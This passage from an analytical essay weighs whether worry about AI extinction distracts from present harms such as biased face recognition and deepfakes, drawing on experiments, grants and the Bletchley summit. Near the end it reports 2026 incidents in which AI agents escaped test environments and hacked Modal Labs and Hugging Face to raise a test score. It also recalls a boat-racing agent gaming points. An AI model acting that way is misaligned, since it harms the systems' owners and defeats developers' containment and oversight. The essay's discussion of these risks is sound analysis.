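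Another reply to McInerney is that extinction would kill marginalised people too. This is true, and it is a good reason for anyone who cares about them to take extinction seriously. But a plan for preventing extinction could still treat them unfairly, as the volcano lecture shows. The reply also doesn't address the other half of the definition, permanent stagnation. Nobody has to die in that case, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe at all.

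### An objection from inside the field

That disagreement is central to the criticism that Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made of their own field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the dominant definition depends on three beliefs that most people probably don't share:

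- Transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human.
- Total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist.
- Strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, that is an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. They also mention a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male. The survey gives some support to McInerney's remark about the man at the centre of the picture, although it covers only one association and they report nothing from it about race.

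The philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. In the revised version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what it is. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp see no reason why someone who mainly values freedom or equality should agree.

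The vague definition also causes plain mistakes. One of McInerney's guests said that some people put the chance of AI driving humans extinct this century at one in six. That appears to be Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from any cause. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media keep confusing this estimate with the chance of extinction.

They support McInerney's diagnosis but propose nearly the opposite remedy. She would widen "existential risk" to include the destruction of particular peoples. They would study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which societies are good, because almost everyone can agree that extinction is bad. Other papers go further. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean human extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) insists on distinguishing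 extinction from mass death, the collapse of civilisation and loss of human control. These changes would remove the contested idea of potential but still exclude colonial famines. Even the broader category of "global catastrophic risk" often requires something like the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Words and priorities

Whether to call a genocide "existential" is mostly a question about words. Nobody in this dispute denies that genocides destroyed peoples, or that extinction would be different because no one would be left to recover. If one word covered both, researchers would need another for extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments* criticises the AI researcher Joy Buolamwini for moving between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them, but it finds similar imprecision in Yoshua Bengio, who takes extinction very seriously. The label still matters to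 McInerney's side because it attracts attention and money, which "local terminal risk" would not.

Changing the vocabulary would not end the dispute about priorities. The dispute is about how much weight to give people who may never exist, and whether the loss of a people, with its language and way of life, is worse than the same number of deaths spread across the world. Bostrom's arithmetic counts lives, so it gives no extra weight to the loss of a people. Ord's milder position, as Cremer and Kemp describe it, is to spend some money on non-existential catastrophes because they could make an existential one more likely. That would justify spending existential-risk money to prevent a genocide, but only because of what the genocide might do to everyone else.

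## Does worry about extinction draw attention from present harms?

How people rank extinction against other catastrophes matters most if the two compete for attention or resources. According to the distraction claim, they do, and present harms get less attention or fewer resources than they would if people didn't worry about extinction. Heavier coverage of extinction isn't enough to show this. Newspapers could print ten articles about extinction for every one about deepfakes without reducing their coverage of deepfakes, since the ten might have replaced articles about football.

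The claim could be about public attention, money, or lawmakers' time. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others, because newspaper readers, charitable foundations and ministers make decisions differently.

Drage and McInerney made a claim about attention. In the notes to their 2023 episode on the pause letter, they say they explore why long-term harms get "way more attention" than immediate ones. Taken literally, this doesn't claim that one draws attention from the other, although the word "distraction" in the episode's title hints at it. McInerney's remark about "airtime" is similar, and she didn't mention diverted money or neglected laws when she described her work to the University of Auckland. Drage goes further by complaining that obsessions with utopia and apocalypse obstruct change, which concerns action as well as attention.

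A guest on The Good Robot said that tech billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune with Skype, had put millions of dollars into research on existential risk. That is a fair point about who shapes the field, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might have given it to pandemic research, or kept it.

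Other critics make stronger claims. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms shifts resources and legislative attention. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats, including the unfair distribution of AI's risks and benefits.

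### Harms that already have victims

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed some present harms from AI in Scientific American in 2023, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care. Making a sexual deepfake requires only software and ordinary photographs of the victim, who is usually a woman or girl.

Face recognition harms people in a different way. Police compare a picture of a suspect with a database, and the software returns the faces that look most similar. If it is worse at telling Black faces apart, it will more often point the police to an innocent Black person. Police still decide whether to arrest that person, but they base the arrest on the software's match.

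Some AI systems cause harm without involving images, and none of the harms described here depends on a forecast about AGI. Brauner and Chan recount how the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to look for fraud, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

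Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

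The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
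|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the change didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential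 ones, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading about doomsday makes a person care less about bias, but weaker evidence against the version Drage and McInerney hold. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with one front page has to leave something out. The experimenters also chose which headlines people saw, while McInerney's complaint about airtime concerns which headlines get written. Reading five headlines on one day also can't reproduce the effect of three years of news.

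Hoes was careful about this, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some people who worry about extinction have been less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) better interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

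### Attention outside the experiment

Google searches offer a rough check on what people look for on their own. In search data from January 2022 through 2023, after adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about AI extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright, and a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, since some other event could have affected both kinds of search, and most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI.

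Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of extinction talk, also saw sudden jumps in their Twitter followers in the spring of 2023. This seems to count against the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms, though they may have gained some of those followers by arguing about extinction. Bender can't work on wrongful arrests while she is rebutting predictions of doom, so extinction talk might be distracting the critics themselves.

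Extinction may not hold people's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise people, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the story involves them. Their message test with 1,063 respondents supported talking about closer harms instead. But the closer harms they name are lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, so a public that stopped worrying about extinction might worry about those before face recognition.

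Public worry about extinction seems to have faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had dropped the subject and started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. If worry about extinction had been keeping present harms out of view, those harms should have received more attention when it faded. This is one outlet's impression of the public mood, and it went out of date in September, but it suggests that ordinary life may draw more attention away from present harms than worry about extinction does.

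### Grants, laws and a summit

The little evidence there is on funding counts against the claim that worry about extinction draws money away from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms too, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline.

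These grants rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations take months to decide, so a change in attitudes in May might not affect grants by August. Both groups might also have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The best evidence for the distraction claim is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credits the summit with moving long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) identified subjects the summit omitted, including the racial and gender patterns in the prison data used to train criminal-justice systems.

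Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the choice of topics meant a whole body of research on AI ethics and regulation was "effectively being ignored" (Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024)). He asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate when they already knew the risks and the remedies.

The organisers replied in advance that they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a two-day summit, provided that somebody does address those problems. Mittelstadt also warned against using frontier AI as an excuse for not regulating. But the excuse may not be what prevents regulation, since a government that doesn't want to regulate hiring software or face recognition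 will probably find another reason if it can't cite extinction.

Elsewhere, policymakers addressed both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but not out of excessive concern about extinction. In Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning shows that legislators had noticed the danger of distraction, but doesn't show whether they avoided it.

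By 2026, Mittelstadt was using AI companies' own fears to argue against them. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that the public pays for AI and keeps it going, so people should not settle for talk of growth from companies that call their own products an existential danger. Talk of extinction can evidently help critics of the industry as well as hinder them.

### Can the same remedies serve both?

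Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it, think the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is false because the two dangers have common causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. They give the example of an AI system meant to direct care to the sickest patients. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The developers of the boat-racing agent made the same kind of mistake. The other cause is competition without much accountability, which leads companies to release systems before checking them properly.

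They propose four remedies:

- public control over the computing power and data that developers use
- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human oversight of critical decisions
- more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects

Audits are the clearest example of a remedy that could address both present harms and extinction risk. Auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope they could also catch a system that was learning to escape human control. Legal liability might help with both too, since a company that had to pay for damage would have a reason to prevent wrongful arrests as well as break-ins. Because no one could be punished after extinction, liability would have to reduce that risk by penalizing the smaller accidents that came first.

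Even when extinction risk and present harms call for the same remedy, people still have to decide how to use it. An auditor who spends a week testing whether a model can copy itself can't use that week to test whether it treats women fairly. The argument also fits sexual deepfakes badly, because the software usually does exactly what its user wants. Brauner and Chan accept that work on extinction risk sometimes differs from work on present harms.

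*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* makes a more ambitious attempt to join the two causes, arguing that present harms could make existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also gives a slightly odd reason to care about wrongful arrests, which would be bad even if they didn't affect humanity's survival.

### Is the danger still speculative?

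Much of the distraction claim's appeal comes from a contrast between real victims and imaginary ones. In 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, notes that the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". Its title refers to the usual answer, which is that the bigger a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

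The contrast between extinction risk and present harms became harder to draw in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In one case, an agent broke into Modal Labs and Hugging Face to get a better test score. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

These incidents support two steps in the argument for extinction risk. First, a capable system pursued its goal by means nobody intended. The boat that circled for points did the same, but it stayed inside its game. Second, the barriers developers had put around their agents failed. Loss of control is therefore now a present harm, and its first victims were companies.

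The later steps remain untested. An agent that breaks into a company for a better test score may have no aim beyond the test. That case doesn't show that the agent wanted to survive, would have resisted being switched off, or could have beaten people working together to stop it. OpenAI found out and paused training. Causing human extinction would take far more than breaking into a company, and the incidents don't show how likely an AI is to do it.

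In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, published in October, Archer and Suhendra (2026) take a position between the two sides. Their subtitle is "But they still pose risks." People can reject the idea that AIs are rebelling and still want to know why security failed, because an agent can break into other people's computers just by following its instructions too literally.

### What Drage and McInerney could say back

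Neither Drage nor McInerney appears to have publicly answered Hoes and Gilardi, or Brauner and Chan. Their published argument is fairly easy to defend against the experiments, because it is about what the media and the industry choose to discuss, and the experiments removed that choice. The summit at Bletchley Park supports their argument. At the end of the *Good Robot* episode on existential risk, Drage said that "the slow violence of capitalism is not as sexy" as a sudden crisis, which is a plausible account of how editors and ministers pick their subjects.

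They could also accept most of what Brauner and Chan propose. Giving the public a say over which models companies build is close to McInerney's wish that people feel free to refuse AI. She might add that audits alone don't give people that freedom, since an auditor checks a system that somebody has already decided to build.

The break-ins pose a harder problem for them. Drage's book came out in July, the same month Axios reported the attack on Modal Labs and Hugging Face, so she could hardly have covered it there. Whether extinction gets too much airtime, as McInerney complains, depends on how likely it is. If the chance is negligible, almost any airtime is too much, but if it is one in twenty, three roundtables out of four may be about right. McInerney calls the doomers' predictions hype, but she hasn't said which step in their argument she thinks fails.
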